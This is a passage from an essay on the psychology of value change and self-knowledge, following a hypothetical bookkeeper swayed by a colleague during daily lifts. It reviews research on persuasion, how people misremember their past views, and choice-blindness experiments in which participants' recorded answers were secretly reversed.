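Rokeach's method doesn't work in every direction. McLellan describes a study by Waddell in which black students at a southern American university saw data meant to make them rank a "black value system" above a world at peace. Their rankings differed from a control group's immediately afterwards, but not three weeks later. Waddell saw this as a weakness in Rokeach's theory. McLellan replied that the students had probably never thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so the data revealed no conflict between their values and their self-image. That explanation came after the fact, but it fits McLellan's broader view that an experimenter can use only the self-image people already have. Dennis would have had little success telling Ruth that she was a cheat at heart, but he could use her belief that she is a good friend.

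### How a passing shift becomes a lasting one

Bardi and Goodwin combine these mechanisms in a single model, which describes a value as a mental structure connected in memory to many situations. A value usually stays stable because people remember events that fit it, forget or reinterpret events that don't, and seldom think about the value itself. Something in a person's surroundings has to trigger a change, which can then happen by two routes.

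On the *automatic* route, a cue activates a value without the person thinking about that value. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has moved from a culture that puts the group first to a more individualistic country. Her flatmate suggests a day at a spa. Because the flatmate speaks the local language, the woman thinks of the spa's pleasures sooner than its cost. She has no urge to resist because she doesn't know her values are involved. Experiments have found temporary effects of this kind. In one, people at home in both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures that evoked one or the other. They gave more importance to personal values after the Western pictures and to social values after the Chinese ones, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case.

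On the *effortful* route, something such as an argument, a lesson or one of Rokeach's tables makes a person think about a value and reconsider how important it is. She knows that someone is questioning the value, so she can also resist. Bardi and Goodwin therefore believe that direct persuasion causes only a small part of the value change in ordinary life.

The first change by either route usually fades, because the old value still has more connections and soon takes over again. For the change to last, similar cues or challenges usually have to recur until the new priority has as many connections as the old one had. Occasionally, one long discussion is enough if the person relates its conclusion to many parts of her life. The routes can also combine, as when a cue recurs so often that she starts to think about the value it evokes.

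A daily lift to work fits this model well. It supplies the same cues and challenge about two hundred times a year, and the change on any one morning could be too small to notice. However, Bardi and Goodwin built their theory from separate findings, and no experiment has followed people through a year of such conversations. The nearest evidence comes from changes in people's circumstances. In a two-year Australian study, people who had been through more life-changing events showed more change in their values. Another study found that employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later. Researchers did not assign the events or jobs at random in either study, so other differences between the people may explain some of the change.

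The experiments can support firmer claims about causes, but they are narrow. Most of the ones Russo and colleagues reviewed used university students and measured values within a single session, though one measured them after four weeks and another followed people for three months. Most tried to increase concern for others, which participants probably already approved of. They provide little evidence of how easily someone could persuade an honest person to give up honesty.

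### Attachment, gratitude, guilt and approval

Dennis might have changed Ruth's values even with poor arguments, because she had become fond of him. Emotional influence works partly through the mechanisms above. Affection, for instance, makes a pairing more pleasant and gives people a reason to agree. But some feelings also temporarily change what matters to a person.

Attachment is the best studied of these. In three experiments by Mikulincer and colleagues, which Russo and colleagues include, some participants looked at a picture of people being supportive or recalled a parent helping them when they were upset as children. They then rated benevolence and universalism as more important than a control group did. The researchers attribute this to feeling safe, which they say gives people a more positive view of others and more attention to spare for them. This kind of influence needs no message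 about values. It is also unspecific, since feeling safe with Dennis might just as well have made Ruth kinder to the labourers whose wages she pays.

Fear can also raise the importance of caring for others. Joireman and Duell found that after thinking about their own death, people who had mostly valued their own success gave more weight to self-transcendence than similar people who had thought about toothache. But the effect reversed if they had first read about an ambitious student whom everyone admired. The differences were small, and the experiments concerned fear of death rather than fear of losing a friend's approval. Still, the results suggest that frightened people may turn to whatever is presented to them as admirable.

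The theories behind the review's experiments don't deal with gratitude or fear of losing approval, and the evidence on both is mainly about behaviour. In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, a stranger asked people to buy raffle tickets. Those he had earlier brought a soft drink bought about twice as many as those who had received nothing, whether or not they liked him. Asch found that people agreed with a mistaken majority far less often when they could write their answers privately, so they had evidently been agreeing partly to keep the group's approval.

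Behaviour can still shape values. Bardi and Goodwin, drawing on the psychologist Daryl Bem, argue that people learn what they care about partly by watching what they do. Suppose Ruth lets one of Dennis's small claims through because she owes him for petrol and dreads a silent drive home. She doesn't think of herself as someone who would bend the rules in return for lifts, so she may decide that she did it because friends matter more than receipts. If she does this repeatedly, that explanation may become true. Bardi and Goodwin also argue that people come to value what their surroundings reward and play down what they can't pursue. Dennis could therefore influence Ruth's values without arguing, by being warm when she talks about loyalty and cool when she mentions the rules.

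Rokeach's procedure may work by making students feel guilty. The experimenter in effect tells them that they are selfish, and the students in McLellan's study who saw the tables without that comment hardly changed. McLellan didn't measure guilt, so this is an inference, and embarrassment at differing from other students could also have contributed.

Emotional influence is easy to overlook because people focus on whoever or whatever their feelings are about. Ruth would describe her fondness as a fact about Dennis, who is kind and funny, rather than as an influence on her priorities. Such influence can be legitimate. A year of kindness is a good reason to care more about someone, and a person whose values never responded to affection would be missing something. It would be different if Dennis had offered the lifts to put her in his debt.

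### Do people sense influence as it happens?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't say what has influenced them. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with whatever causes seem plausible, much as an onlooker would. Critics have replied that the stockings are an odd test because people who examine identical things from left to right may simply favour the last one. If so, the shoppers missed an order effect that few people have heard of, and they might still recognise more familiar kinds of influence.

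People tend to expect familiar kinds of influence, such as political messages and advertising, to sway others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the *third-person effect* in 1983, after finding it in several small surveys. Any one of the people surveyed might be right, but they can't all be less easily swayed than average, so at least some must be misjudging either themselves or others.

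Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton tried to find out which. In *Right About Others, Wrong About Ourselves?* (2004), they compared people's estimates of how much persuasive material had changed attitudes with the actual change. People judged the effect on others fairly well but underestimated the effect on themselves. This suggests that Ruth might estimate her own change better if someone asked her how much a year of Dennis's talk would change a typical bookkeeper than if they asked about her directly.

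The most recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) had people guess whether a hidden colour was red or blue after seeing six coloured squares. Each square came from a source labelled with its chance of being right, and the researchers had carefully explained that a source labelled 50% was no better than a coin toss. People still treated these useless sources as if they were right about 60% of the time. In two of the experiments, with 64 people in total, participants also rated how much a given type of source had influenced each choice. The more the useless squares had favoured the colour they chose, the more influence they reported, so they apparently knew that worthless information was swaying them.

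Participants may have inferred this influence rather than introspected it. Someone who had chosen blue and remembered several blue squares from the useless source could infer that they had influenced her, just as an onlooker could. Ota and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. People who gave a source more weight generally also reported feeling its influence more strongly, but for the useless sources this was true in only one of the two experiments. The task also made influence unusually easy to report. The squares had been on the screen moments earlier, each with its reliability printed above it, and the researchers asked about influence every time. Ruth had no reliability labels on Dennis's remarks, and nobody asked her at the office door how much the drive had affected her.

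The studies conflict less than they seem to. People can often report an influence when they know where to look for it and the effect is immediate. They do worse when the cause doesn't occur to them or when they have to compare their present view with an earlier one. A slow change of values involves both difficulties. The experiment with the squares shows that noticing an influence does not remove it.

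### What warnings and practice can do

A warning helps most when it gives people time to prepare. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told some teenagers ten minutes in advance that they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. The talk changed their opinions less than it changed the opinions of teenagers who learned its subject just before it began. The usual explanation is that the teenagers who were warned early used the time to think of objections.

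Warnings are less effective against influence that contains nothing to object to. Fiedler and colleagues told half of their listeners that the recording might repeat some points and that they should ignore any repetitions in their judgment. Those listeners still preferred B, by 60 to 55. Fiedler and colleagues compare the instruction to telling someone not to learn. If a friend had warned Ruth in January that Dennis would try to win her over, she might have answered his arguments better, but his company would have been just as pleasant. Warnings about biased AI systems are limited in the same way.

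People may also ignore a warning because they think it applies to someone else, which Sagarin and colleagues (2002) called the *illusion of invulnerability*. They taught students to recognise advertisements that rely on fake experts, such as an actor dressed as a stockbroker. The lesson worked best when students first rated such an advertisement and were then shown that it had fooled them. Telling students that they were vulnerable achieved little. In another experiment, the training still had an effect a few days later, outside the laboratory. But students could check for this one advertising trick by asking whether the expert was real, and no equally simple question reveals whether a friend has an ulterior motive for being kind.

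*Inoculation* goes further than a warning by giving people a weak attack to practise on. William McGuire developed it in the 1960s using beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. These beliefs turned out to be fragile. In an experiment he ran with Demetrios Papageorgis, an essay attacking them cut agreement from about 12.6 to 6.6 on a 15-point scale. Agreement after the attack was 10.3 among people who had first practised refuting some objections, compared with 7.4 among those who had only rehearsed arguments in favour.

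Most people absorb many of their values from their surroundings and never have to defend them. Bardi and Goodwin, as well as Russo and colleagues, discuss research which found that asking people to write down why a value matters could change how important they said it was, unless they already had reasons for it. In experiments by Bernard and colleagues, some participants wrote arguments for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it. Afterwards they rated equality about 0.57 standard deviations higher than people who had not prepared. Supporting arguments also helped, unlike in McGuire's work, and so did reading a list of reasons. The researchers tested the defence straight away, against a single essay.

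Ruth might therefore have protected her honesty by working out, before the lifts began, why she wouldn't approve a friend's false claim and how she would answer someone who called the rule petty. But the exercise protects whatever values a person holds when she does it, so if Ruth first did it in December, she might be protecting the priorities Dennis had given her.

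## How well do people remember what they used to value?

Ruth wrote nothing down in January, so in December she has only her memory of what she valued then. Even if she remembered nothing, she would probably be about right if she assumed her values hadn't changed, because most adults' values change slowly. Her memory is useful as a check only if it would let her notice when her values had changed.

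### How much values change in ordinary life

Researchers measure change in values by giving people the same questionnaire years apart. They usually report *rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores on a value. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if earlier ranks don't predict later ones. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 people in their twenties and found that rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) found high stability over three years among nearly 4,000 adults aged 25 to 75. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review covering 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high stability even through major transitions,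 and only small average changes.

The figures are lower in a longer Dutch panel. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020. Rank-order stability was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the shortfall from 1 was already there after a year, and much of it is probably noise. People answer a little differently from day to day, and the panel measured two of its nine values with a single question each. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* cites earlier work in which answers given only six weeks apart correlated at 0.75. If nobody's values had changed in the first year, noise alone would explain the 0.53, and true stability over twelve years would be 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83. Some people presumably did change in that year, so the true figure is between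 0.44 and 0.83.

Ruth wants to know about her own ranking of values rather than her place among other people. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The youngest group, aged 16 to 28 at the start, changed most. Over the twelve years, the importance they gave to an exciting life fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and the importance they gave to security rose by about a third of a point. The average importance of achievement, hedonism and conformity didn't change in any generation, though individuals may have changed in opposite directions that cancelled out.

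Values may be stable partly because people choose surroundings that suit them. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues studied new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values fitted their new setting soon after they arrived. It was mainly the migrants, who had changed their work, friends, language and country at once, whose values then moved closer to those of the setting.

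The best-known example of a larger shift comes from Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont, where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students' politics in the 1930s. Most students came from well-off conservative families, while the teachers and the most admired older students were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with about 15% of those in their last two years. Newcomb also followed individual students and found that they became less conservative at college. When he and his colleagues contacted the women again around 1960, most were still liberal. In 1984, nearly three-quarters preferred the Democrat Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of women of similar age and education. Newcomb thought that many had kept their views because they chose husbands and friends who shared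 them.

Newcomb's study shows that a few years among people one admires can affect political attitudes for half a century. It measured those attitudes, so it doesn't show that the women reordered their values. Ruth's circumstances changed much less than those of a Bennington student or a migrant. She kept her job, home and family, and gained one persuasive companion. A large change in her values would be unusual, but she can't rule it out.

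### How much people think they have changed

People readily say they have changed when psychologists ask about a whole decade. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some participants reported how much the importance of Schwartz's ten values had changed for them over the past ten years, and others predicted how much it would change over the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people see the present as the point at which they have finally become the person they will remain.

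Whether this is an illusion is disputed. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected that the researchers never followed people over time to see how much they changed. They compared one group's memories with another group's predictions, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate past change rather than underestimate future change. For personality traits, Quoidbach and colleagues could cite a separate American panel in which measured change was about as large as the change people remembered, but that comparison did not cover values.

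Another objection is that, for statistical reasons, predicted change could be smaller than remembered change even if people understood themselves perfectly. Suppose a man thinks that in ten years he is equally likely to care one point more about security or one point less. His best single prediction is no change, even though he is sure he will move by one point. A woman looking back over ten years knows which way she moved, so she reports a change of one point.

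After finding that undergraduates remembered opposing values rising in importance together, Foad and colleagues ran three more studies, bringing the total to 934 participants. The remembered change was again generally larger than the expected change. Older participants more often remembered success and power becoming less important to them as their concern for others grew. These memories are closer to the trade-offs that *The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four studies that followed people over time.

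The undergraduates may still have been partly right. Leijen and colleagues cite research in which young adolescents came to care more about self-enhancement and openness to change. A 19-year-old student thinking about her past may well think of herself at 13. Foad and colleagues had no earlier ratings against which to check the students' memories.

One of their studies suggests that people may rate their present values differently when they compare themselves with their past, which would be a further problem for someone in Ruth's position. Students who rated their past, present and future values side by side gave present openness to change an average of 5.02 on a scale from −1 to 7, compared with 4.03 among students who rated only the present.

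### Memory for earlier opinions

To test how well people remember their past values, researchers need an answer that each person gave at the time. In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell published an experiment in which students said how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later, the students wrote essays arguing against student control, and many were somewhat persuaded by their own arguments. Some then gave their current opinion, while others tried to recall their answer from the week before. The recalled answers resembled the new opinions, as if the students' views had not changed.

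In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students about bussing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration, then put students who agreed with one another into small discussion groups. Each group included an accomplice who argued strongly for the other side, and the students' opinions moved towards his. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, warning that they would check them against the original forms. Even so, the students' recollections were closer to their new opinions than to their old ones.

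Students who had not taken part in a discussion recalled their answers well, but this is weak evidence of good memory, because someone whose opinion hasn't changed can get the right answer by reporting what she thinks now. Both groups may have done this, but it worked only for the students who hadn't changed their minds.

The pattern also appears over longer periods and outside the laboratory. Gregory Markus (1986) analyzed a panel survey of Americans who had been in their last year of high school in 1965, and their parents. Both groups gave their positions on several political issues in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also tried to recall what they had said nine years before. Their recollections depended more on their views in 1982 than on their answers in 1973.

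The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that a person who wants to know what she used to think starts from what she thinks now, because that comes to mind easily, and then applies a belief about whether such views change. If she believes that people's views on bussing don't change, she infers that she has always held her present view. This inference can feel like remembering, and it is correct whenever her view has in fact stayed the same.

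Beliefs about how much people change can be badly wrong. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents expected personality traits to change less than nearly everything else. In panel data from 166,971 people in four countries, average changes in traits were comparable to changes in income, health and life satisfaction, and often larger. The survey asked about people in general and didn't cover values, but someone who assumed her own honesty was similarly stable would tend to remember always having been as honest as she is now.

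Ross's theory also explains why people who say they have changed a great deal in ten years can overlook a change from last month. Most people think a decade is long enough to mature, so they infer that their views used to be different, but they don't expect their opinions to shift over several weeks, so they infer that their recent views were the same. They can make either inference without recalling what they actually thought.

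### Recalling a quarter of the change

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) provides data for estimating how much of a change in their beliefs people notice. Early in the semester, American undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (complete disbelief) through 5 (unsure) to 9 (complete belief). The researchers invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, and 128 took part in the first experiment.

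Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words on research into spanking. Wolfe and Williams assigned the texts at random, so about half the students read one that supported their belief and half read one that opposed it. After some memory and comprehension tests, the students rated their belief again. The experimenter then took that sheet away and gave them another, on which they had to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester. The second experiment, with 117 students, was similar, except that the students read on paper and could take notes.

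Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' scores to combine the two camps. In the averages below, 1 is the most extreme version of a student's original position, and higher numbers are closer to the opposite view.

| Experiment and text | First rating | Rating after reading | Recalled first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
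| 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text moved by an average of 1.79 points, from 2.23 to 4.02. On average, they recalled starting at 3.58, which implies a move of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change. Only students whose first rating was 3 or below on the reversed scale could take part, so a first rating as high as the average they recalled would have excluded them.

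A simple formula describes such a recollection as a mixture of the old rating and the new one:

recall = w × old + (1 − w) × new

Here w is the weight of the old rating. If w is 1, the person remembers perfectly, and if it is 0, she reports her present view as her past one. Rearranging the formula gives:

w = (new − recall) ÷ (new − old)

The weight of the old rating is also the share of the change that people perceive. It is about 0.25 in both experiments, calculated as 0.44 ÷ 1.79 in the first and (3.92 − 3.48) ÷ (3.92 − 2.18) in the second.

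Suppose Ruth rated how far she puts honesty ahead of loyalty on a scale from 0 to 10, and would have answered 8 in January and 4 in December. If the January rating has a weight of 0.25 in her memory and the December rating has 0.75, then in December she would remember her January rating as 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. She would think her rating had dropped by one point instead of four, and might reasonably decide that the change wasn't worth worrying about.

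Ruth can't correct her memory by running the formula backwards, because she doesn't know her weight. If she remembers 5 and now answers 4, a weight of 0.25 would mean she started at 8, while a weight of 0.5 would mean she started at 6. If her weight were 0, she would remember 4 wherever she had started, and no calculation could recover the original answer.

### How far the result carries

The quarter is an average over groups and may not describe any individual. The same figure would result if a quarter of the readers remembered their first answer exactly and the rest gave their present view. Ruth might belong to either group.

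The way Wolfe and Williams chose their participants also affects the estimate. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even without any influence, because chance helped make the first answer extreme. This probably explains why students who read a supporting text also moved towards the middle, by 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second. If students who read an opposing text would have moved as much anyway, the text changed their beliefs by about 1.4 points in each experiment. They perceived 0.44 points of that change, which raises the perceived share to a little under a third.

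The formula divides by the change in rating, so when that change is small, an ordinary memory error can produce a meaningless result. In the second experiment, for example, the supporting readers recalled an average of 2.75, slightly beyond their new rating of 2.65, which gives a negative weight.

Wolfe and Williams tested how well students understood and remembered the text by asking them to recognise its sentences, answer questions about it and list its evidence. None of these scores predicted how accurately students recalled their first belief rating. The researchers caution against reading much into such null results. They also mention later work in which they varied whether people gave their present or past belief first, and the order made no difference. Students who changed their beliefs more also misremembered them more, but part of this link is arithmetical, because the researchers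 calculated both the change and the error by subtracting from the same first rating. Noise in that rating would therefore push both numbers in the same direction.

A more serious difficulty is that the students may have had little to remember. Most had no children, and Wolfe and Williams suggest that some may have made up their minds about spanking only when they took the survey. Two months later, a long text full of evidence was fresher in their memory than a number they had chosen on an online form. Ruth has been making decisions about honesty for decades. She has probably thought and talked about it far more than the students had about spanking, which might give her old view more weight.

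Ruth's situation could also make remembering harder. The students knew they had just read an argument for one side, and they had to look back only a couple of months. Ruth's view would have shifted gradually over a year, with no clear point at which the old view ended. No study has measured the weight for a value that changes this way, so the figure of a quarter is useful to her mainly as a warning that people can remember a large change as a small one.

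### Remembering oneself across an election

In *Did I really used to be like that?*, Silver, Meyer and colleagues came closer to testing memory for values. They surveyed 193 Americans once about two weeks before the November 2020 presidential election and three times after it. Participants rated how well 20 traits described them and how central their beliefs about 28 issues, such as abortion and the death penalty, were to their identity. In the first two surveys after the election, they also tried to recall their ratings from the previous survey.

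After only two or three weeks, participants misremembered how central the issues had been by about 20% of the scale. Their memory was slightly worse, by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, when the election fell between the two surveys than when both came after it. The ratings themselves also changed more across the election. Memory for traits was about as inaccurate, with errors of around 1.5 points, but the election made no difference to it.

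Silver and colleagues use the word "values" for these ratings of issues, but they are not values in Schwartz's sense. The researchers measured the size of each error and ignored its direction. Random slips would therefore count as errors too, so the result doesn't show that people pulled their past ratings towards their present ones. Because there was only one survey before the election, it is also hard to separate the election's effect from the effect of answering the questions for the first time.

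In another test in the study, participants described recent events in their lives and in politics and rated how positive each one was. Weeks later, the researchers showed them their descriptions and asked how they had originally rated the events. Even with this reminder, people misremembered their ratings, and they did worse when the election fell between the two sessions, especially for political events. Similarly, Ruth may correctly remember telling her sister in January that she could never cover for a cheat and still misjudge how strongly she felt when she said it.

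### When people exaggerate change

The same study found an error in the opposite direction. Participants remembered their past traits as worse than they had reported at the time, with weaker good qualities and stronger bad ones. Someone who makes this error can believe she has improved when she has stayed the same.

Ross's theory predicts such errors whenever people expect to have changed. In 1984 he and Michael Conway offered students a study skills course that had little effect on their grades. Afterwards, those who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had originally rated them, while students still on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course gave students a reason to think they had improved, and they could see an improvement by remembering their earlier skills as worse. This bias affects any research that measures change by asking people to rate their past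 selves.

People can exaggerate changes in their opinions too. Wolfe and Williams discuss experiments in which people read evidence on both sides of a controversial issue. Participants often say afterwards that the evidence made their original view more extreme, but researchers who compare ratings from before and after the reading tend not to find this change. Some of the evidence that balanced information makes people's views more extreme may therefore reflect people misremembering their original views.

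In the formula, a weight above 1 means exaggerated change. If Ruth would have answered 6 in January and answers 4 now, but remembers her January view as an 8, her weight is (4 − 8) ÷ (4 − 6) = 2, so she sees twice the change that took place. If she hasn't changed at all, the formula can't describe her mistake, because any mixture of 4 and 4 is 4.

Ruth could make either mistake. She has long thought of herself as an honest person, and that belief would lead her to remember her values in January as much like her values in December. But she has also read about people who changed under a friend's influence, and she now distrusts Dennis's lifts. If she already suspects that he has corrupted her, she may remember being a stricter bookkeeper in January than she was.

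## Do people notice when their stated views are swapped for the opposite?

Ruth's memory of her old values might mislead her even if nobody interfered with it. Other people can also misreport what she used to think, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose Dennis falsely tells her, "You said last spring that a friend comes before a form." She might object, or she might accept it and explain why she holds that view. Psychologists have studied how people respond to false reports like this, usually only minutes after those people gave their real answers.

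### From faces to moral principles

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to substitute the rejected one. People objected at the time in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others they explained a choice they hadn't made, for example by saying they liked the woman's dark hair. The researchers called the failure to report such a swap *choice blindness*. The explanations are a form of *confabulation*, which means sincerely giving reasons that didn't cause one's choice.

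Few people care which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral views. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether being moral means following society's rules or weighing the consequences of one's actions. The rest rated statements about issues then in the news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

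The survey covered two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper with the original statements covered a set of reversed ones. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off the page. When she turned back, her ratings stood beside the reversed statements, so a 9 for forbidding the surveillance had become a 9 for permitting it. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which were now reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated each position as a question, such as "so you do agree that" the government should be allowed to do this.

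Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed statements about current issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a problem usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

The reversals people accepted moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so not all of these people had started out near neutral. People were more likely to correct a reversal if their original answer was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had answered 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

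Many participants then defended the reversed view. Hall and colleagues gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who didn't know the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

### What remained a week later

Because Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, they couldn't test whether the new views would last. Strandberg and colleagues still found shifts a week later in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, on Swedish political questions such as whether the state should take over schools from local councils. Participants marked their answers on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it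 meant. The others also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button.

Participants corrected about half of the swaps in each experiment. In the first, 28% corrected both swaps, 40% corrected just one and 32% corrected neither. So people don't divide neatly into those who notice and those who don't, and catching one false answer is poor evidence that someone has caught them all.

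A few minutes later, participants answered the same questions again on paper. People who had accepted a swap and only confirmed the false answer had moved about 20 points towards it, and those who had also argued for it had moved about 30. After a week, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. Attitudes barely moved on the questions the software had not altered.

The comparison between arguing and confirming is weaker than it looks because it leaves out everyone who corrected the swap. People asked for reasons corrected more swaps (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so the answers they still accepted may have been ones they cared less about, which would also be easier to shift. When Strandberg and colleagues included the corrected swaps, the arguing group had moved only about three points further, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguing may help some people catch the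 error and make others more likely to keep the false answer, but the experiments can't establish this.

The evidence that a false record changes attitudes is firmer, because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. Across all participants, including those who corrected the swap, attitudes moved further on the altered questions than on the unaltered ones. On a 100-point scale, the average difference was about 5 points after a week in the first experiment, and about 7 in the second. These shifts are modest, but each participant had seen the false answer only once, whereas every morning Dennis could repeat his claim about what Ruth had said.

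Strandberg and colleagues, like Bem, think people infer their views partly from their own behaviour, so they see the shift as a reasonable inference from bad evidence. Being able to give reasons for a view seems to confirm that one holds it. People who accepted a swapped answer and defended it for longer didn't shift further. Among people who corrected a swap, however, those who spent longer on it had moved slightly further towards the false answer. The researchers' informal impression was that these people had often begun to defend the false answer before realising the mistake.

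A more recent study, *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025), tested beliefs that many people build their lives around. The researchers reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, a substantial portion of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Their religious attitudes then shifted toward those answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Religious people were no less likely than atheists to detect the swaps.

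### Who notices?

Ruth would probably expect to catch a false report about something as important to her as honesty. The evidence only partly supports her. In the second of Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people corrected more swaps if their answers were extreme or confident. People also corrected more if they did well on three puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong (for example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much is the ball?). Interest in politics made no difference. But in the 2012 survey, politically active people were better at spotting reversals on current issues than on general principles.

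*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* tested more directly whether people are more likely to notice a swap when the view is important to them. Its 118 participants reported how extreme each of their political attitudes was, how central it was to them and how committed they were to it. They corrected 58% of the swaps, and only extremity predicted which ones they corrected. People can apparently miss a swap even when the view is central to them. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a small effect of centrality.

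Some swaps are much easier to notice than others. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers altered people's answers about whether they had broken rules, for instance by cheating in an exam. Participants noticed almost every change. People can remember whether they cheated, but they may never have decided whether rules matter more than consequences, and they can probably think of good reasons for either answer. Ruth might likewise protest at once if Dennis said she had signed a false claim years ago, but be less sure of herself if he said she had always put loyalty first.

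### Noticing and saying nothing

All these figures count what people report. Someone who notices a swap and politely carries on looks the same as someone who misses it.

Grassi and colleagues tried to tell the two apart. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the more beautiful one in each. Eight times, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph as their choice. It stayed on the screen for five seconds before they had to explain why they had chosen it, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

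Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps as they happened but identified 84% afterwards, with few false alarms. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, yet afterwards they identified nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. Fluent reasons are therefore poor evidence that a person hasn't noticed a swap. Many of the participants who mentioned only some of the swaps had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault.

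Participants' pupils widened about as much after swaps they didn't mention as after swaps they did. Grassi and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a failure to notice is reluctance to speak up.

The evidence that people notice swaps they don't mention is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women. They mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, and could later identify only 29% of those they hadn't mentioned, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Their pupils widened even after swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise. An earlier team found the same widening but attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap, and we can't tell from pupil size alone which is right. Identifying a swap later also doesn't prove that someone noticed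 it at the time, because a participant who knows about the trick and sees both pictures again may work out which one she must have preferred.

Some of the results on moral views might also be explained by participants who noticed the reversals but said nothing, though neither experiment tested this. Hall and colleagues anticipated the objection and told participants that there was no hurry and that nobody would judge their opinions. They also pointed out that anyone can correct a misread question without embarrassment. After the experiment, they asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They argue that someone who has just defended the opposite of her own view has a strong reason to claim that she noticed, yet few people made that claim. Those who had accepted reversals seemed truly surprised to learn of the trick.

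The lasting shifts also suggest that some people who stayed silent hadn't noticed the swap. Someone who knows that the tablet shows the wrong answer, and keeps quiet out of politeness, has little reason to give an answer close to the wrong one on paper a week later. A few people might do so to appear consistent. Others may have noticed and decided to accept the new answer, which Grassi and colleagues think happens when people have no strong preference. Some participants in the moral and political studies probably missed the swaps and others noticed but said nothing, but no one has measured how many did each.

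### Whom people blame for a mismatch

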